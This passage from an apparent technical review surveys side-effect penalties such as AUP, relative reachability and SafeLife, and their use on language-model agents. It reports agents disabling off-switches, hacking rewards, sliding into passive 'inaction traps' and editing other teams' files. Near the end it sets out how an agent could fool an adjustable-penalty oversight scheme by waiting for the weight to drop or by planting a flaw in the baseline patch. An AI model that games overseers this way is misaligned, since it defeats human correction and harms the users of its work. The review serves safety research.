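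| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Because only one part changed at a time, the failures can be traced to their causes. Switching AUP to the initial inaction baseline affected only the vase task, and ignoring gains affected only the off-switch task. These results agree with Krakovna and colleagues (2018), even though most of the agents here planned instead of learning. Relative reachability failed the same two tasks in both studies.

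Passing the off-switch test means less than it seems to, because an agent that never moved would also have passed. The agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best possible result was to be shut down without completing the task.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and counted gains. They inferred this from the other rows of their results table and did not test it. Krakovna and colleagues tested that combination in the sushi, vase and box gridworlds, where it did well, so the off-switch is the main case left untested. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the table without the row for relative reachability and states the prediction as a fact.

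### What happened when γ and λ changed

Turner and colleagues also varied the learning agent's settings. In the crate task, the agent did best with γ at about 0.996. When γ was low, the heavy penalty for moving hindered the agent, and when γ was closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary values.

The penalty for movement grows quickly as γ falls. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward only once, when the agent reaches a distant square. Each step away from that square lowers the attainable utility by a share of 1 − γ compared with standing still, which is 10 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.996. With the default λ of 0.67, ten such steps add up to a penalty of 0.67 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.03 at γ = 0.996. Completing the task is worth at most 0.33 after AUP's penalty for ending the episode, so the agent with γ = 0.9 does better by staying where it is.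 The auxiliary goals in the experiment gave some reward in every state, which probably made the actual penalties smaller.

The experiment doesn't show whether a patient agent is more likely to exploit the timing of a penalty, because changing γ in AUP alters both the agent's patience and the size of the penalties.

The results for λ were more encouraging. When λ was small, the agent began to push the crate into the corner, and when λ was above 1, it never finished a task that ended at a goal square. The default of 0.67 lay safely between these values. In the crate task, the safe range was wide enough to find by trying a modest number of values, although Armstrong and Levinstein feared a designer might miss it. The number of auxiliary goals mattered little, since five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's prospects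 on very different goals tend to rise and fall together.

### The future-task method with exact and approximate values

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) compared four kinds of agent. One had no auxiliary reward, and another was rewarded for being able to return to the starting state. The other two had the future-task reward, one with and one without the baseline that filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

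The setup was more realistic than in the earlier studies in two ways. The researchers chose the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, which a designer could do without knowing the hidden score. The agents also estimated the effect of a no-op from their own experience, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried one. These estimates gave results similar to those from a perfect model.

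An exact version of the method stored the value of every future task in every state. An approximate version used a small neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could get from one state to another. Besides the sushi and the box, the environments included a vase on the shortest path to a goal and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. The figures are per-episode averages over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones.

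| Auxiliary reward | Interference, sushi | Side effects, vase | Side effects, box | Side effects, two boxes and coins | Side effects, three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
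| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the starting state protected the vase but none of the boxes. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent can't do its task and still return to the starting state. Once it has lost that reward, pushing boxes carelessly carries no further penalty.

The baseline reduced interference by more than 90 per cent in the approximate version and eliminated it in the exact one. It made no difference to side effects in the other environments, where nothing changes unless the agent acts.

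The approximate method prevented a smaller share of side effects as the puzzles grew. It left 12 per cent of the side effects caused by an agent with no auxiliary reward in the vase puzzle, 22 per cent with one box, 27 per cent with two and 35 per cent with three. The exact method was not an alternative for the three-box puzzle, because it ran out of memory. The neural network may not be the only cause of the decline. The exact agents used γ = 0.99, which gives a future task 20 steps away a value of 0.82, while the approximate agents used γ = 0.95, which gives it a value of 0.36. The approximate agents also had to earn only 90 per cent of the full task reward, so the researchers could choose larger weights for them.

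None of these environments included a test for offsetting. The future-task agent with a baseline would probably put a rescued vase back on the belt, because it has the same incentives as the discounted relative reachability agent that scored 0 on that task in 2018. Krakovna and colleagues did not test their proposed remedy, a reward for every step that the vase remains intact.

### Results for each baseline

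The table combines the three studies. "Yes" means that at least some agents with this baseline showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping events the agent did not cause | Yes, except with unreachability | No with exact values, 0.05 times per episode with approximate ones | No |
| Undoing finished work | No | Yes, except with undiscounted measures that count only losses | No |
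| Disabling the off-switch | Yes in the tests by Turner and colleagues, no in those by Krakovna and colleagues (2018) | Yes, if relative reachability or attainable utility counts only losses | Yes, if AUP counts only losses or looks one step ahead |
| Pushing a box into a corner | Only with unreachability | Only with unreachability | Only with unreachability |
| Leaving a door open after going out | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
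| Postponing harm or making a drastic change early | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-restriction, or quitting to avoid penalties | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In the table's tested rows, the stepwise inaction baseline does best. It avoids both interference and offsetting, and it also protects the off-switch if AUP counts gains and looks further ahead. But the faults that led Krakovna to abandon this baseline, such as the open-door problem, are in the rows that were not tested.

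### Why short episodes say little about discounting

An agent gains little by delaying a penalty in a 20-step episode. A penalty at the end counts for 92 per cent as much as one at the start when γ = 0.996, and 82 per cent as much when γ = 0.99. Delaying harm for the whole episode would therefore avoid less than a fifth of the penalty. In the earlier example of the thin drum, which leaks after 500 steps, the delay removes more than 99 per cent of the penalty.

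A drastic early change also takes time to become worthwhile, at least 70 steps for the robot that breaks through a wall. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested planned nine steps ahead, so they would never have found such a plan, even in an environment that allowed it.

None of the three studies varied the agent's own discount factor while keeping the penalty the same. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) varied only the discount inside reachability, and the effect of that discount on offsetting is the clearest experimental result about discounting so far. The prediction that more patient agents have a stronger incentive to interfere or offset still comes only from the formulas and has not been tested. A simple test would fix γᵣ and λ, vary γ, and make the unwanted behaviour reduce task reward enough that only a patient agent would choose it.

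The small size of the worlds also helped the methods. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a world with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AUP should scale better because it only has to learn values for a limited set of auxiliary goals. In the sushi environment, the belt moves exactly one square after each action, so the agents never faced the random events that can bring back the incentive to interfere.

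### Newer gridworld tests

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty similar to AUP in situations where causing damage is the right thing to do. The environment is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats that stand in its way, and in some versions a person is trapped in one of them.

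In the simplest version without a trapped person, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8 to 99.5 per cent. In a more complicated layout, it raised the share from 50 to 67 per cent. When a person was trapped in the vat on the shortest path, the agent without a penalty rescued that person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but only because it smashed the vat to get past. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3 per cent. It rose to 99.8 per cent when the researchers added a reward for improving the trapped person's prospects, which they estimated with the same auxiliary goals.

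The penalty worked as intended in both cases. It is the same whether an agent smashes a vat for a shortcut or to save a life, so the designer has to account for that difference in another part of the reward. Tong and colleagues also varied the weights of the penalty and the added reward, usually together, between 1 and 20. With weights of 1, agents still smashed empty vats to reach the goal sooner, while results were nearly the same across the larger weights. Vats break as soon as they are smashed, so the experiments didn't test the one-step comparison on delayed effects.

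Language models can now play text versions of the older gridworlds without any training on them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 only the grid, their position and the available actions. In the box environment, the models' visible reward exceeded the hidden score by 6.4 to 9.5 points on average. In another text version of the same task, pushing the box into the corner lowers the hidden score by 10, so a gap of this size suggests that the models caused the side effect in most episodes, although Çağatan and Zhao do not consider the gap large. The models had no side-effect penalty, so the result shows only that the original problem persists.

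The off-switch results show that a good score can be misleading. In this environment, a model may step on a tile that interrupts it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score for not avoiding the interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. Training smaller models with reinforcement learning widened the gap between visible and hidden reward, but this training did not use the box or the off-switch.

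Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested warnings instead of a penalty. Over nine episodes, a language model plans each episode in full, learns which steps were dangerous but not why, and writes rules for its next attempts. In the box environment, the direct path gives a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the safe detour gives 43 for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached a median hidden score of 43 with warnings and 35 when they reflected on the visible reward alone. Without warnings, one rule a model wrote was "Never move away from the goal's direction."

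In the box environment, Claude's score fell back to 35 when one in ten harmless steps triggered a false alarm, but in the off-switch environment it learned to leave the switch alone even with false alarms on half of the harmless steps. Gallego notes that every genuine warning came immediately after the dangerous step, and that feedback in real use is often delayed. If a warning came only when a dropped vase hit the ground, the model would have to work out which of its earlier actions caused the damage.

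## Larger environments and language-model agents

Researchers have also tested side-effect penalties in settings much larger than these gridworlds. One study trained an AUP agent in a game with billions of states. Three others, all from 2026, applied such penalties to language-model agents that write code, run shell commands or play text games.

### SafeLife and its side-effect score

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three. Some patterns are stable, some oscillate, and others grow chaotically.

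The agent walks around the grid and can create or remove a living cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each cell it adds to a blue goal area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. If its work on the blue or red cells is undone, it loses the points it earned for that work. Green patterns near the goals don't affect the reward. The agent can destroy a green pattern by removing a single cell, or disturb a moving one by walking past, because cells next to the agent can't come to life or die. Some levels also contain spawners, which continually create yellow cells at random.

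The side-effect score applies the initial inaction baseline once, at the end of an episode, by comparing the green cells with those in a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. Because small differences can grow chaotically, Wainwright and Eckersley run both worlds for another 1,000 steps and record how often each cell is green, rather than comparing two single states. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning one of these maps into the other, where the penalty for moving a cell rises with distance, up to a limit of 1, and the penalty for a missing cell is 1. If nothing in a level is random, an agent that never acts scores exactly zero.

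Because of the extra 1,000 steps, the score includes harm that appears after the agent has left. A pattern that dies 500 steps after the end of the episode loses half its average density. With a discount factor of 0.97, which Wainwright and Eckersley used to train their agents, a loss 500 steps away would have practically no weight.

They chose this value of γ because the agent can lose points it has already earned. With a higher γ, expected gains and later losses nearly cancelled out, so the agent had little reason to explore. With a lower γ, the agent put so much weight on avoiding immediate losses that it often got stuck beside a pattern, holding it in place.

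### A starting-state penalty in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley used their score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would just learn to protect green cells. For training, they used a simple penalty with a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ points whenever a cell departed from its initial state and got them back if the cell returned. In levels without random events, a λ of 1 gave the best compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. Agents with larger penalties tended to do nothing.

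In levels with spawners, the penalty led to interference. The agents preferred to destroy a spawner rather than let it create new cells, so they disturbed the yellow patterns more than agents without a penalty did.

Wainwright and Eckersley report that the penalty also discouraged agents from starting new episodes. During training, an agent that reached the exit went straight to a new level, where the spawners soon caused a burst of penalties. The opposite incentive is to quit an episode to escape its penalties.

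### AUP with a single learned goal

AUP has to learn how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which would take far too long for random goals defined over billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used one auxiliary reward that a neural network derived from the game screen. They trained each agent in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and recorded what it saw. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, learned to reduce each image to one number. This number became the auxiliary reward.
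2. For the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could still collect after each possible action.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task while paying λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| for each action, where Q is the value from the second stage.

The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during the third stage. If it had been high from the start, the agent would have fallen back on the no-op before learning to work carefully.

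This version has no inaction rollouts, so it detects delayed harm only if the learned values already reflect it. Both the agent's return and the auxiliary values use a discount factor of γ = 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 5 per cent of an immediate one.

The discount also determines which changes count as reversible. Suppose the agent can certainly get from each of two states to the other within k steps. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove that, for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the values of the two states differ by at most

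(1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.97, this limit is 2.9 for a change that takes 3 steps to reverse, 16.8 for one that takes 23 steps, and 33.3 for an irreversible one. The penalty for moving a crate aside is therefore small, but the penalty for a change that takes 100 steps to reverse can be 95 per cent as large as that for a permanent one.

The experiments compared AUP with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, run without a penalty. The agent fills goal areas with living cells in the "append" tasks and removes red cells in the "prune" task.

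| Task | Side effects, as a share of those under PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Append, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Prune | About 75% | About the same |

The best result came from the task the researchers had used to tune their settings. In a separate set of runs on the same task with the same settings, agents caused just over half as many side effects as PPO agents, rather than 28 per cent as many, and the results varied with the randomly generated levels. Most of the tests also used the levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the agents caused more side effects, though still fewer than PPO agents under the same conditions.

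Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although the small gridworlds had needed about five. The researchers could not explain this. When the final λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* later summarized the study as showing that AUP scales "without sacrificing performance on the intended task". This overstates the result, because AUP earned less reward in the append task with more green cells.

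Agents with a starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in that task and in the prune task, but they earned less reward. Nothing in those levels changes unless the agent acts, so the penalty nearly matches the side-effect score. In levels with spawners, the starting state differs from what the level would become without the agent's actions, and agents with the starting-state penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

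### When the penalty and the score use different baselines

AUP penalizes the agent relative to a no-op at each step, while the score compares the final world with one in which the agent never acted. The agent doesn't train on the score, so it can't do well by simply minimizing the test measure. The score can also capture harm that the penalty missed. If the agent starts a disturbance that later spreads to a green pattern, the no-op world soon contains the same disturbance, but the world in which the agent never acted does not. AUP prevented much of the damage, but the results don't show whether the rest came from delayed effects, poorly learned values or a penalty that was too weak.

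AUP may also miss side effects caused by the agent's presence. An agent standing beside an oscillating pattern freezes part of it even while doing nothing. The no-op does not undo this, so AUP doesn't penalize the agent for staying there, although the damage may be included in the score. Three of the four tasks had no moving patterns, so they could not test this.

The baselines also treat repairs differently. An agent that breaks a green pattern and rebuilds it can end with a side-effect score of zero, while AUP may penalize both steps. SafeLife doesn't test whether an agent would undo finished work to escape a continuing penalty, because AUP's penalty doesn't continue. The game's reward would also discourage this. If a penalty of λd per step applied to each completed goal cell, an agent that removed the cell would avoid at most 33λd in discounted penalties at γ = 0.97 and lose 3 points,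 so it would gain only if λd were above 0.09.

The tasks were also of little use for studying drastic early changes. SafeLife gives the reward for each goal cell once, so an early change can only save time. The hole in the office wall, by contrast, brought in extra reward at every later step.

### Adjusting the penalty weight during use

Overman and Bayati use the AUP formula to supervise language-model agents without training them. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, starts with several possible actions, each with a utility U that reflects the agent's own preferences. One of them is a conservative baseline action a₀. Several overseers, which can be weaker language models, give each action a score qᵢ. The system then picks the action with the highest

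U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful) and updates the penalty weight:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one.

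The method comes with a guarantee. Let λ₀ be the initial weight and λ* a weight high enough that the system always picks the baseline action. After T rounds, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] ÷ T.

The proof adds up the updates to show that the total loss above the target equals the overall change in λ divided by η. Once λ passes λ*, the system picks only the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, so λ can't rise further. If λ* − λ₀ is 1 and η is 0.3, the average loss after 300 rounds can exceed the target by at most 1.4 percentage points, whatever order the situations arrive in.

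Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch that served as the baseline, a more careful one and a thorough one. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each patch after seeing a few random files from the project.

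| Choice of patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Method with α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Method with α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it, but the overseers' judgement seems to have added little. Choosing the thorough patch at random in 9 per cent of cases and the quick one in the rest would produce flaws in about 5 per cent of patches and solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems. With overseers, 14.3 per cent were solved, which is two or three more problems out of 300.

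The method did better in *Pendragon Rising*, a text game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests for ethical violations. With a target of 10 per cent, it reduced violations from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent and kept 76 per cent of the reward. Overman and Bayati also compared it with fixed-λ AUP in a gridworld where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly the same rate of harm, the adjustable penalty earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. The fixed penalty made the agent wait for up to 33 steps in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

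### Penalizing actions that a program can check

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains language models with a penalty that needs no comparison world. Given the current situation, a program checks whether the proposed action breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting certain files or on calling a customer outside business hours. If so, the penalty applies directly to that action. The model also receives a reward for completing the task and small credits for following rules.

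On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a real shell, this method reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The violations included destructive commands such as wiping a directory. The small model trained, Qwen3-4B, completed a task in only 10 per cent of cases with the penalty and 12 per cent without it, so the result doesn't show whether a capable agent could keep its success rate. The model took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it did not become passive, although the credits may have encouraged some of that activity.

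The training fails if the penalty is the only signal. In a theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi penalized a model for invalid proof steps without rewarding it for finished proofs. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs because the surest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing, which they call the "inaction trap". A similar problem arose in simulated airline customer service, even though the model received a task reward. The rules there had little to do with success, and the model learned not to make risky changes for customers at all.

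### A penalty written into the prompt

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied side effects between teams. Two agents own different files in a shared code repository. If one agent needs a change to the other's file, it is supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer stops responding, the owner often makes the change as a favour, which can break software that belongs to teams with no agent present. For example, one agent needed a larger page size, and the owner raised the limit for every team instead of adding a separate setting.

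The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 200 tasks in which the obvious change would cause harm but a safe alternative existed. The researchers told the agents that everyone would lose 10 points for each failed test of an absent team's software, and showed them their losses after every task. The researchers did not train the agents, but the agents remembered earlier tasks.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that caused harm |
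|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty, with a record of losses | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Error reports, no penalty | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Error reports that identify the exact cause, no penalty | 87.0% | 20.7% |

With the penalty, the number of harmful favours fell from about 68 to 34, while the number of safe ones rose from about 87 to 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from better choices rather than from refusing to help. Still, some useful help disappeared. In one case, the owner made a safe change without the penalty, but with it, the owner only endorsed the change and left it to the absent reviewer.

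The detailed error reports worked about as well as the penalty and did not reduce the number of favours. Because the penalty also came with information about failed tests, the agents may have responded more to the information than to the lost points. The effect on other models is unknown. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, the share of harmful favours ranged from at most 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

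### Which timing problems carry over

The methods differ in what they compare and when they penalize the agent:

| Method | Comparison | When the penalty applies | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP in SafeLife | No-op in the same state | At each action | γ = 0.97 |
| Overman and Bayati | Conservative action in the same state | At each choice | None when choosing |
| Li and Shi | None; a program checks each action | At each violation | None within the penalty |
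| Choudhury and colleagues | Absent teams' tests, which pass at the start | After each task | None; points are added up |

The following predictions come from these rules. None of the experiments with language models tested them.

The language-model methods don't gradually discount harm over time, but they can miss harm that appears too late. In the shared repository, the tests run after each task and the repository then resets, so a failure that would appear a week later incurs no penalty. A fixed rule can penalize delayed harm in full, but only if someone has anticipated that harm, and side-effect penalties were meant to make such anticipation unnecessary.

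A security flaw is a delayed harm because it may do no damage until someone exploits it. Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained flaws, so they could report the loss immediately. They show that a delay of up to D rounds adds D ÷ T to the limit on average loss. With a delay of up to 500 rounds, the limit would come within one percentage point of the target only after about 50,000 rounds. A flaw that nobody discovers would never raise λ.

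**Drastic early changes.** Overman and Bayati's penalty and Li and Shi's both apply only once to a lasting change, so an agent can still have an incentive to make drastic changes early. Removing the discount strengthens this incentive. The robot in the earlier example would gain by breaking through the wall if more than 50 steps remained, compared with about 70 at γ = 0.99. Language-model agents could face the same choice if, for example, disabling a slow safety check saved time on every later task. The software problems in Overman and Bayati's test were independent of one another, so no patch could help with later problems.

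**Undoing finished work.** Resetting the repository between tasks also hides a possible incentive to offset. If changes carried over, the agent would lose 10 points after every task for each broken test. It could collect the points for its work and then reverse the change to avoid further losses, even if a colleague still depended on it. With nine tasks left, this would avoid a loss of 90 points per test.

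Unlike a fixed λ, an adjustable one gives an agent an incentive to wait for a low penalty. An agent that understood the update rule could propose only harmless actions until λ fell to zero, and then propose a harmful one. The loss for that action can't exceed 1, however severe the damage, so the long-run average could still meet its target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Their software test did not include an agent that planned this way, because flaws appeared in the patches at random.

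In the same test, the agent under supervision also wrote the baseline patch. The researchers never told it to put a flaw in the baseline, but a misaligned agent could put the same flaw in both patches. The overseers might then score them alike, and the penalty would be small. Raising λ would not help, because the system would fall back on a harmful baseline.
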